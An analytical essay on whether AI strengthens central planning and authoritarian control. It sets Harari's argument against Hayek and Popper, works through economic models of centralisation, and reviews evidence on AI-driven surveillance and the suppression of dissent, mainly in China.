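Harari's claim that AI improves central decisions would matter even if rulers jailed nobody. Harari (2018) described democracy and dictatorship in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* as two systems for processing data. A democracy spreads information, and the power to act on it, among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates both in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody at the centre could process the information fast enough to decide well, which Harari counts among the reasons the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and machine learning works better with more data. Harari therefore argues that concentrating information and power, once a handicap for authoritarian regimes, may become their "decisive advantage" in this century.

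Harari thinks, for example, that a government would gain an immense advantage in medical research over countries that keep medical records private if it ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to share their records with a central authority. That is plausible, but a government can pool records without centralising decisions. Researchers with a billion genomes in one database could publish their findings, and doctors everywhere could then decide how to treat their own patients. Harari's argument also requires that the centre decide better than the doctors.

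Even then, his claim is about how well the two systems perform against each other over decades, not about how any particular open society would become closed. Autocracies might lose a weakness that used to make them reform or collapse, and voters in democracies might come to envy the autocracies' results.

### What the man on the spot knows

Harari is challenging an argument that Hayek (1945) made in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Socialist economists, including Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied that no board could ever have that information, because the relevant facts exist only as fragments, often contradictory, in the heads of separate people. He accepted that if a planner did know everyone's preferences and every available resource, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic.

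Hayek was willing to leave scientific knowledge to well-chosen experts. His argument was about what he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is idle this week, who has a skill that nobody is using, or which tramp steamer is about to sail half empty. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and it is lost in statistics, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must decide. Harari's best example, genetics, is scientific knowledge, which Hayek was already willing to leave to experts.

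The man on the spot knows almost nothing about what happens elsewhere, and Hayek argued that prices solve this problem. If a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a new use for it, tin becomes more expensive. Its users use less or switch to substitutes, the makers of the substitutes adjust in turn, and hardly any of these people need to know why the price of tin rose.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2014), Popper wrote that it is "easy to centralize power but impossible to centralize all the knowledge" needed to use it wisely. He argued that a planner who cannot find out what millions of people think will try to simplify the problem by making them think alike, through education and propaganda. He therefore thought that ignorance at the centre makes a society less open as well as causing waste.

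Hayek's argument rests on several obstacles to central use of dispersed knowledge, and AI might affect them differently. People may be unable to pass on what they know, there may be too much knowledge for any one body to process, and some of it may not exist until people act.

### A model of cafés and their head office

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, modelled the transfer and processing of knowledge in a business with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain. Each manager can put effort into things that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Ownership matters because it determines what each side can fall back on if they quarrel. A manager who owns the café and its ovens can carry on alone, and so has more reason to study the neighbourhood than one who owns nothing.

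Two numbers describe the trade-off. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together, and it is at least 1. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of a manager's productivity with headquarters that the manager keeps when working alone, and it lies between 0 and 1.

The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they could join the business. Three parties can join in six orders. In three of these, a given manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what a manager can do alone, because in the model the two managers cannot cooperate without headquarters. In one order, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. In the remaining two, the manager arrives last, and ownership makes no difference.

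Suppose that a little extra effort by a manager, working with headquarters and one café, adds 1 to output. If managers own their cafés, the part of their incentive that depends on ownership is 1/6 + α/2. If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager alone can do nothing, but working with headquarters now brings the coordination gain, so the incentive is λ/6. Headquarters' own incentive is never weaker when it owns everything. Central ownership therefore produces more whenever λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

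λ > 1 + 3α.

With α = 0.3, the condition holds when coordination makes effort more than 1.9 times as productive. It is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can also be better at a lower λ if headquarters' own effort is valuable enough.

So far, headquarters could run a café without knowing what its manager knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then suppose that this knowledge is tacit, so the manager uses it but cannot readily write it down or pass it on, and that a café is worthless without it. Owning the second café now adds nothing to headquarters' dealings with the first manager, because headquarters lacks the second manager's knowledge. The coordination gain no longer affects the comparison, but the harm from taking away the managers' fallback remains. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is, which is their version of Hayek's argument.

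AI changes the answer if it makes the manager's knowledge transferable. Software trained on sales records, transcripts and sensor data may capture what only the manager used to know. If so, headquarters can acquire that knowledge along with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. A coordination gain that was irrelevant before may then determine the outcome.

Headquarters could still have more information than it can think about. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extended the model to N managers and let headquarters process the affairs of only K of them. A café that headquarters owns but has no time for brings no coordination gain, and its manager has lost the fallback all the same. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

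λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten managers and α = 0.3 again, the coordination gain has to exceed about 6.8 if headquarters can handle two cafés. The threshold falls to about 2.7 if it can handle five and about 1.4 if it can handle all ten. A chain in which coordination doubles the value of effort meets the condition once headquarters can handle seven of its ten cafés. AI raises this capacity, K, because models can read more at once, look up relevant facts in very large collections and reach an answer faster.

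However, N may also rise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observe that machines multiply the contingencies that somebody has to consider. If K rose from two to ten while the number of units to coordinate rose from ten to fifty, the threshold would still be about 6.6. Harari assumes in effect that AI will improve the centre's ability to understand the economy faster than it makes the economy harder to understand. That may be right, but the model doesn't establish it.

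### From shops to states

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mostly from American retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that a manager's responsibility was to execute the plan, "not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its software was generating each store's replenishment orders. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. The four largest retailers' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

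All this fits the model, but most of it happened before modern AI and could have other explanations, such as cheaper transport or the wave of private-equity buyouts that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe. The market-share figures are weaker evidence than the story about cookies, because large chains may dominate an industry and still let their managers, rather than headquarters, decide what to stock.

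Some writers generalize from such developments to whole economies. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who claims that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model does not by itself support that claim, because it concerns the ownership of assets in firms, and applying it to states is an extrapolation. The parties in the model agree at the outset on whichever arrangement produces the most, and then share the proceeds. Citizens make no such agreement with a dictator, who may prefer a poorer country under firmer control. A café chain also buys flour at a market price and loses customers to rivals when it misjudges them, whereas a planner of the whole economy would have neither market prices nor rivals to reveal its mistakes. On politics, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry mainly about rich companies that lobby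 governments and filter what the public reads, and about people who see less reason to educate themselves, rather than about a state that plans well.

An earlier and simpler version of the argument is more informative about power. In *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) imagined a wholesaler and a retailer who split their revenue equally because each has information the other needs. Each bears the full cost of working harder but receives only half the return, so both work too little. With the example's fractions multiplied by 32, their joint surplus is 6, or 3 each. Then the wholesaler's AI learns to assess local demand as well as the retailer can. The wholesaler hires the retailer at cost and has both of them work the efficient amount. The surplus rises to 8, and the wholesaler keeps all of it because the retailer has lost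 all its bargaining power. Brynjolfsson and Benzell warned that centralised information could lead to "inequality, corruption or even totalitarianism", although their example doesn't include a government.

At least one study has tested Hayek's idea inside a state. In *Hayek, Local Information, and Commanding Heights*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2017) studied Chinese state-owned firms between 1998 and 2007, when higher levels of government handed about 1,500 of them down to lower levels. The farther a firm was from the government that supervised it, the more likely that government was to hand it over. This tendency was stronger in industries where firms' performance varied widely and in places where communication was difficult, as measured by road density. Distance could have reflected some other factor, so they also looked at firms that the government had moved inland in the 1960s and 1970s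 for fear of war, whose locations had nothing to do with decisions made decades later, and found similar results.

This supports Hayek, because a central authority gave up control where it was likely to know least. It also gives Harari some support, because if easier communication makes a distant government more inclined to keep its firms, AI might lead it to take some back. But distance mattered much less for firms in strategic industries under the central government, where the authorities seem to have valued control more than local information. Xu, who co-wrote the paper, doubted in *Hayek, Local Information, and the Decentralization of Chinese State-owned Enterprises* (2018) that big data could replace local information, because preferences, local shocks and new ideas could not "yet" enter the data. Companies and governments record far more about preferences and shocks today, so the doubt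 about new ideas is now the strongest of the three.

### Knowledge that flows outwards

Headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, Goldfarb points out that a franchise's skill in marketing and supply chains is held at head office, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. If AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner might acquire head office's ability to forecast demand and manage stock, and no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility, but answer that central direction will still be more attractive where coordination matters greatly and managers can do little alone.

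Their own formula gives a rough idea of how good that answer is. Knowledge that flows outwards raises α, because managers can do more by themselves. With two cafés, raising α from 0.3 to 0.8 lifts the threshold from 1.9 to 3.4, a serious obstacle to central ownership. With ten cafés and a headquarters that can process all of them, the same change lifts it only from about 1.4 to 2.0, and even complete autonomy would lift it only to 2.2. So more capable managers are a fairly weak defence against centralisation in a large organisation with plenty of processing capacity.

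Goldfarb's better reply is that people may not need a common owner to coordinate. Shopify, an e-commerce company, gives small sellers shared tools for logistics, payments and analysis, but the sellers still run their own businesses. The model excludes this possibility by assumption, because the coordination gain arises only when headquarters owns the cafés. If platforms can supply most of the gain without taking ownership, a large λ is no longer a reason to centralise. The kind of technology may also matter. Huang and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that information technology encourages firms to delegate decisions while communication technology discourages it. AI could have either effect, because it can give a shop manager expert advice or give head office a detailed view of the shop.

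Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and by late 2024 about 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. Goldfarb adds that wide access will depend on regulation and on competition between developers. Here again a state differs from a firm, because a government can decide which models its citizens may use, while a café chain cannot stop the restaurant across the road from using AI. Goldfarb's comment is about organisations and does not address the political question. But he notes that anyone who derives a command economy from the model should accept that the opposite assumptions would lead to an age of democratic entrepreneurs.

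### Knowledge that nobody has yet

According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Lange came to regard the market as an outdated computing device and thought an electronic computer could solve an economy's equations in less than half a second. Harari similarly attributes the Soviet failure to a shortage of processing power. That diagnosis has not really been tested. Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for Soviet planning in 1962, but the authorities balked at the cost. But a planner also needs the numbers that go into Lange's equations, and solving the equations faster doesn't supply them.

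*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a defence of markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, distinguishes two things that markets do. They aggregate information, and computers can plainly help a planner do that. They also elicit information. Workers and consumers often cannot say what they know or want until somebody offers them a choice at a price. On a stronger view, which Goldstein and Salib trace to a 1968 paper by Hayek, the information does not exist until people produce it by choosing, so no AI could collect it from them in advance.

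Cosmos Institute's example is the Walkman. Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched it in 1979 although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People wanted one only after they had seen it. This is good evidence against planning by survey, but less clearly against planning from the top. Morita overruled the rest of the company, and a stubborn director of a state enterprise might have done the same. But Sony could learn whether people wanted the Walkman because customers were free not to buy it. And if Morita had given in to his colleagues, another firm could have tried the idea.

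A planner could imitate part of this process by using AI to propose thousands of products, putting them in shops and tracking what sells. The experiment would be informative only if people could refuse the products, so the planner would have to leave them a good deal of economic freedom. This is a real but narrow limit on central control, because a government can let people choose what to buy without holding free elections.

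Cosmos Institute also argues that much human judgement will remain beyond AI. A bank manager, for example, senses from a client's posture and way of speaking that something is wrong with a request for more time to repay a loan. Any data on such meetings would depend on what somebody had earlier decided to record. This may be right, but Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, and cars now drive themselves. An argument about what machines cannot learn can be refuted one skill at a time. The argument from discovery is stronger, because it would apply even to a machine that had learned everything people already know.

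A recent simulation illustrates how much the comparison between planners and markets depends on what each has to discover. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computational planner with simulated markets in an artificial economy of 150 sectors. The planner's demand data contained errors, but its average welfare loss in the test worlds was still only 0.11, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one. Fernández Salguero warns against reading this as a victory for planning. The planner had a table showing how much each industry needs from every other, which the firms did not use. Supplying that table is an example of what Hayek criticised in 1945, when he complained that economists who take the data as given "assume the problem away". About 41% of the sectors in a typical world had no firms, and the code fixed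 the planner's violations of rights at zero. Innovation appeared only as a penalty, so neither side could invent anything.

Economists have proved general results in favour of markets, but these are weaker arguments against AI planning than they look. Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) cites theorems from 1974 and 1982 which imply that no other mechanism can reach efficient outcomes with as little information as competitive markets. This was a strong argument against planning when planners relied on clerks and telegrams, but it doesn't show that a planner able to handle far more information must fail. Goldstein and Salib add that where markets have no failures, a planner cannot make anyone better off without making somebody else worse off. Markets do have failures, including monopoly and pollution, and Goldstein and Salib accept that the debate then depends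 on whether democratic governments can fix them.

### A planner who knows enough

The economist Daron Acemoglu agrees that Hayek was concerned with the creation of information as well as its use. But Acemoglu (2023) has a simpler objection to planning by AI: the planner may have bad aims. In the early 1930s, Stalin had enough information to work out the right allocation of grain, but he used it to extract as much grain as he could, and the resulting famine killed five million Ukrainians.

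This weakens Harari's history as well as his forecast. Some of the Soviet Union's worst decisions served the aims of the man who made them, so better information processing would not have prevented them. It might have helped the collectors find more grain. This also limits the protection Hayek's argument offers against tyranny, because a ruler who knows far too little to run an economy well can still know enough to starve a province.

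Acemoglu also doubts that markets will keep information dispersed, since companies such as Google and Microsoft themselves centralise it. He thinks governments may now have to regulate to preserve the decentralisation valued by Hayek, whose admirers usually cite him against regulation. Regulation gives the state more authority, so it is safe only where people can still hold the state to account.

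### Whether better planning would close a society

If AI did let a ministry plan much of an economy well, the effect on private life, one of the four tests of openness, would depend mostly on what the ministry had to know. Harari's medical example requires a government to take everyone's DNA, with or without their consent. Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind is less intimate, such as the location of half-empty ships, so planning freight or steel might leave private life almost untouched. Planning health care, housing or careers would require detailed records about individuals, and planning careers would also mean making some of people's most personal decisions for them.

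Elections could survive AI-driven central planning. Huang and colleagues note that Britain's Labour government nationalised industries and promoted planning after 1945, and that voters peacefully removed it in 1951. But that government planned far less than a ministry with AI might, so the precedent is only partly reassuring. A ministry that decides which factories get materials and which towns get work could reward loyal districts before every vote, and after several elections the opposition might have little chance of winning. Local control doesn't guarantee accountability to voters either. When Chinese governments transferred firms to lower levels of government, the higher levels still appointed the officials below them, and voters gained no power to remove anyone.

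Criticism could become easier if the ministry published its data and forecasts, because critics would have better material than any opposition has had before. It could become harder if the ministry kept them secret, because someone who thought the plan was failing would have only personal experience to set against a model trained on the whole country's records. Popper objected that Plato's *Republic* would stop political change, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. That objection applies even to well-informed rulers, because a state whose guardians nobody may contradict is still closed. The rulers might not stay well informed for long either, since people who fear the ministry have a reason to send it false reports.

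Better central knowledge could help minorities. Popper thought that planners impose uniformity because they cannot keep track of individual differences. A planner who could keep track of them would have less need for uniformity, and could in principle provide different schools or food for people who want them, but might not choose to. Doing so would also be harder for small groups, because they are more likely to be among the rare cases for which machine learning has little data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that it can fail in such cases, though it copes well with common patterns.

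Harari recounts that in October 2017 a Palestinian labourer in the West Bank posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him when they realised the mistake. Anyone on the spot who read Arabic could have corrected the translation at once. Better software would prevent some such errors, but it would not give people in his position a vote over the authorities that have power over them.

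## How surveillance and prediction suppress dissent

Stopping a protest takes much less knowledge than running an economy well, which may require knowledge that nobody has yet. A ruler mainly needs to know who is organising the protest, who might join, and what these people are afraid to lose. Soros's claim that AI makes control easier is about this kind of knowledge.

To suppress dissent through surveillance, the police must collect records, link those that concern the same person, recognise people in new footage or messages, predict who will cause trouble, and punish or reward them. Other people notice and become careful. AI saves labour at every step, though more at some than at others, and each step brings its own mistakes.

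### From footage to a file

For years, Chinese police collected more data than they could process, as the newsletter netaskari points out. By 2021, the "City Brain" of Pudong, a district of Shanghai, took in footage from at least 290,000 cameras, according to *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Facial recognition had taken over some of the monitoring in the 2010s, but officers still needed a face on file or a category that engineers had prepared in advance, such as an illegally parked car.

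Language models combined with image recognition let police search footage for someone they know only from a description. An officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times investigation into Chinese procurement.

Other systems raise alarms automatically. Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, wanted software to detect gathering crowds in real time, but its procurement document did not specify which crowds should trigger an alarm. ICWA's *From keeping records to keeping watch* explains that such software learns from past footage what is normal in a place, then flags whatever is rare. This method causes many errors because rarity is a poor guide to intent. A funeral procession, for example, is rare on most streets. Software can also misidentify objects. In Baltimore in October 2025, a system mistook a teenager's snack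 for a gun, and armed police ordered him to the ground.

Police can use surveillance to obstruct dissent without AI, by matching ID numbers across records. China's Golden Shield Project, a police programme that began operating in 2003, connected local population databases with ID checks at hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2020) describes how the system alerts local police when a blacklisted petitioner books a journey to Beijing, and they send officers to stop the trip.

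AI helps with records that have no identifying number, such as images of faces. The German broadcaster DW reports that police dashboards can now map people's acquaintances based on how often cameras record them together. In 2025 police in another Shanghai district awarded a $200,000 contract for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System". A program that counts encounters may mistake two strangers who wait at the same bus stop every morning for associates, and once that link is in a file, later searches will repeat it.

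Language models can also gather scattered posts and articles and summarise them in a dossier, work that an analyst used to have to do by hand. According to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (2026), operators who appeared to be working for the Chinese state used Anthropic's model Claude for this between December 2025 and August 2026. Their subjects included Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, and Tibetan organisations. Many of these people live outside China, beyond the range of its street cameras. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation, which it disclosed in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

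Once police have a file on someone, recognition can be very quick. In 2020 a newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security reported that Hangzhou's system had matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The police chose to publicise this success, so it doesn't show how often the system misidentifies people.

States can also use recognition to identify people long after the event. Someone who wrote a slogan on a wall at night used to run little risk unless a police officer was passing. In Russia, the authorities used surveillance footage to identify a pensioner in Astrakhan who had written "No to War" on buildings, and he received three years of restricted freedom. A 15-year-old girl got 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the name of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states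 are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026), which reports both cases, argues that a state has less need to show force if citizens know it can identify them afterwards.

### Looking for a thousand organisers

Picking out an unknown organiser from a whole population is much harder than recognising a known one. Suppose that 1,000 of a region's 10 million people are organising protests, and the police have a program that correctly classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else. It flags 990 organisers, along with 99,990 of the other 9,999,000 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 101,000 people flagged is an organiser.

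In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) use similar arithmetic to argue that autocrats face a trade-off that better computers cannot remove. Police who flag people on weaker evidence harass more innocent people and cause resentment, but they miss more real opponents if they demand stronger evidence. The trade-off is real, but a ruler may find these numbers quite acceptable.

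The list makes the search about a hundred times more efficient. To find one organiser, officers would need to check about 10,000 people at random, but only about 102 from the list. At an hour per name, 50 officers could check the whole list in a year. If a second test were also 99% accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the list to about 980 organisers and 1,000 innocent people. In practice, a second program using the same records would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

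A ruler can also act on much weaker evidence than an honest court would accept. Imprisoning someone on a 1% chance of guilt is outrageous, but an officer can briefly question someone at home without being sure they are guilty, and the visit may frighten the neighbours as well. These visits would still deter organising, because an organiser has a 99% chance of receiving one and anyone else only a 1% chance.

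The errors matter more if the police repeat the search. Suppose they run it every month, and each month's mistakes fall on people at random. Within a year, about 11% of the innocent, or 1.1 million people, would have been visited at least once. Many would conclude that obedience doesn't protect them, which is the backlash Anastasopoulos and Lian expect. If the mistakes kept falling on the same religious minority instead, far fewer people would have a grievance, so the ruler might be safer even though the society would be less inclusive.

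An accuracy of 99% is also generous. To measure it, the police would need to know who the real organisers are, and a model trained on past arrests learns only whom the police arrested. People adapt too, by leaving their phones at home or inventing new code words. Language models should be better than keyword filters at guessing what those words mean, but they cannot analyse conversations people have in person without their phones.

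### Punishments, rewards and the social credit score

Predictions do harm when officials act on them. Prosecutors in Shanghai use a program called the 206 System to assess how dangerous suspects are and to help decide whether to arrest them. Two academics with inside access, cited by Ryan and colleagues, found that decisions drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but not how accurate it was.

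Shanghai has since added language models to a system that reviews evidence and proposes sentences. A prosecutor who disagrees with the system's recommendation to prosecute must explain why and complete an approval form. A comparable system in Anhui province reportedly cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50 to 70%.

The procedure saves a lot of labour, but it also makes the machine's mistakes less likely to be corrected, because disagreeing with the machine means paperwork while agreeing takes no effort. In Xinjiang, early versions of a police platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and officers had orders to follow it without question. Trials seldom correct such errors. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, and the conviction rate was 99.7%.

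*China’s social credit score*, from the German research institute MERICS, describes the country's social credit system as fragmented, barely digitised and mostly about businesses. Many people outside China believe instead that the government already rewards and punishes everyone through a single score. Soros described a system close to this in 2019, although Horsley's *China’s Orwellian social credit score isn’t real* had objected in 2018 that no such system existed.

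The popular picture of social credit has some basis in local experiments. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises a study of a north-eastern city of a million people, given the pseudonym Meritown, which set out rules for scoring its residents in 2019. Some cities penalised people for things as minor as missing a dinner reservation. According to the Independent Media Institute (2025), criticism grew, the central authorities called in 2019 for penalties to be imposed only through formal legal channels, and some cities switched to rewards alone. By late 2023, cities had altered or closed many of the schemes, and a researcher quoted by The Wire China (2023) spoke of a "post-social credit era". According to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, the government published draft laws in 2020 and 2022, but China had not enacted a national law as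 of January 2026.

Soros's forecast of a national score has so far been wrong. But the police can stop a petitioner at a railway station without such a score, so its absence is weak evidence that surveillance fails to suppress dissent.

### Whether police AI reduces unrest

The best direct evidence that surveillance suppresses dissent comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines 9,267 news-based records of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with data on police purchases of facial-recognition AI, drawn from nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

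Police bought more of the software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area between a county and a province) was one standard deviation higher, police purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how widely a quantity typically varies. Because police buy more of the software where unrest is common, simply comparing prefectures could make it look useless even if it prevents a lot of unrest.

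To get round this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which police budgets don't affect. When people elsewhere in China are protesting, conditions such as thunder help to predict whether unrest will break out locally too. An algorithm selected the best predictors from 18 weather measurements and their combinations. The researchers then tested whether weather conditions that favour unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI.

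Without the control variables, and with everything measured in standard deviations from the average, their first estimate is

unrest = 0.92W − 0.01A − 0.23(W × A).

Where the local police have bought an average stock of AI, a one-unit rise in how strongly the weather favours unrest increases unrest by 0.92. Where their stock is one unit above average, the same rise increases unrest by about 0.69, or a quarter less.

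The reduction was larger when police bought AI and high-resolution cameras together. Beraja and colleagues say that one standard deviation more of this combined stock halves the effect of the weather, though the estimates in their table imply a cut of 62 to 70%. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which supports the idea that software that recognises people matters more than the number of cameras.

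Beraja and colleagues also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which should not affect unrest. If the main result arose only because well-run local governments buy more technology and also have less unrest, these purchases should appear to reduce unrest too. Their estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as the main estimate and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Past unrest did not explain the main result either.

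The evidence is still weaker than it appears from the headline. Two of the four estimates for AI alone, each of which uses different controls, are significant only at the 10% level. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a result that strong 5% to 10% of the time. The margins of error for police AI and the placebo also overlap. The four estimates for AI with cameras are statistically stronger.

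The result concerns how much unrest rises when the weather favours it, so it does not mean that a quarter of protests disappear. In average weather, prefectures with larger combined stocks of AI and cameras had more unrest, perhaps because police buy where they expect trouble. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott, though the pattern held for each type.

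The study also found that the firms that sold the software benefited. After winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, they produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts suffered no detectable harm. Access to police data is a likely reason for the gains, because a company can use what it learns from millions of faces in other products.

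This somewhat supports Soros's view that autocracies can turn makers of instruments of control into national champions. But most of the new products were small advances. Facial recognition may also be a favourable case, because its developers need exactly the kind of data police collect. Police footage is less obviously useful to a company building a general language model.

Beraja and colleagues state explicitly that AI is not yet the main source of China's political stability. Their data predate today's language models. Current systems can do much more than recognise faces, but citizens have had several more years to learn to avoid them, so the effect could now be larger or smaller.

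### Arrests in place of welfare

Xu Xu argues that when dictators learn more about what their people think, they tend to arrest more opponents and spend less on public services, even though they could use the knowledge to give people what they want. Without surveillance, people can hide their opinions, so a dictator cannot tell committed opponents from the mildly discontented. Buying off the committed opponents is too expensive, so the dictator spends money on services for everybody, which keeps the mildly discontented from protesting and leaves the committed opponents without followers. Once surveillance reveals who the committed opponents are, arresting them is cheaper, and the dictator has less reason to be generous to everyone else.

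Xu Xu compared Chinese counties that received parts of the Golden Shield Project at different times. Counties in prefectures that completed the first phase by 2005 later spent 4 to 12% more on public security than the others, depending on the estimation method. The second phase added street cameras, which 660 counties and districts piloted. Political detentions there rose by about 0.1 per county per year relative to the rest. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled.

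Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance than elsewhere. The shortfall in welfare and similar spending was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so shifting money to security cannot fully explain it.

The evidence on arrests is more convincing than the evidence on public goods. Four of the eight measures of public goods in the camera counties showed no detectable change. Three of the other four were harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops, which depend on many things besides officials' desire to win people over. But the gap in detentions had closed by 2017. Xu Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents by then, or that the rest had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

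If Xu Xu is right, surveillance harms even people who never thought of protesting, because they lose some of the benefits they received when the ruler knew less. There would also be less reason to hope that a well-informed central authority would look after its citizens better.

### What police and censors do with language models

Chinese police quickly announced that they had adopted DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Hangzhou added it to its City Brain in February 2025. That month the police of Weiyuan County, in Gansu province, said their version could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. But *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, October 2025) found that most police applications were still pilots, that officers mainly used the model to draft documents, and that local policing remained extremely labour-intensive. The field changes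 quickly, so police may well have gone further since.

Plans have continued to grow. In May, HRIC (2026) described a leaked platform built for police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, to track foreigners. In September, Hong Kong's chief executive announced an "AI City Brain" that would analyse data from across the government in real time. An official said it was not meant for watching individuals, though the proposal includes tools for law enforcement.

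Mali, a much poorer country, offers the clearest sign that surveillance is getting cheaper. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a single consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile operators. People linked to the Iranian government also used Claude for surveillance. A state that could never have hired a team of engineers may no longer need one, though one consultant's work doesn't prove that the Malian system finds the right people. Anthropic can cut off such users, but that protection is limited because anyone can download and modify a Chinese open model, as Global Voices notes.

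Censors seem to have automated more of their work than police have. Ryan and colleagues report that AI now does much of China's online censorship, deleting banned material within seconds. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has a system that scores users by the risk they pose and increases the penalties for repeated violations, so it keeps a record of the user as well as removing the post.

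More than 100 job advertisements show that companies still hire people to interpret satire, coded language and shifting political sensitivities. They also need reviewers who read Uyghur and Tibetan, which most commercial models handle poorly. The Chinese state is now paying for models in these languages, with the stated purpose of monitoring what their speakers write and say. These speakers may soon lose the little privacy that using a small language gave them.

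### Fear, habit and protest

Surveillance can also change the behaviour of people the police never visit. Xu Xu's later research, summarised in Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022), combined an experiment, a national survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 Tianjin explosion. It found that digital surveillance deters political participation, and suggested that governments can expand it without much resistance because it is unintrusive.

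Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to the cameras and reassess the risk. The effect on political protest may not fade in the same way, because someone who has stopped worrying about a small fine may still fear prison.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think that much of this fear rests on a "panopticon bluff", named after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. People who believe that AI monitors everything will censor themselves even when nobody is watching. The bluff fails when they see the system make mistakes or officials abuse it. When customers of rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to a protest after a corruption scandal in 2022, local officials reportedly turned their Covid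 health codes red, which barred them from travelling. Officials could do this with a list of depositors, without any prediction. But the incident showed the whole country that a supposedly medical system could be used as a political weapon.

In late 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns, shortly before the government abandoned Zero Covid. They were angry partly about the digital controls themselves. Hong Kong's protesters had earlier used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women without a headscarf, but women continued to defy the rule. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of Iranians in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979.

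These cases show that mass protest can happen despite surveillance. They don't show that surveillance has no effect, because nobody can count the protests that fear prevented. They are compatible with the findings of Beraja and colleagues, who studied mostly local unrest. The police can deal individually with twenty people outside a town hall, but when millions share a grievance, they cannot visit everybody at once, and there may be no small group of organisers whose arrest would stop the protest.

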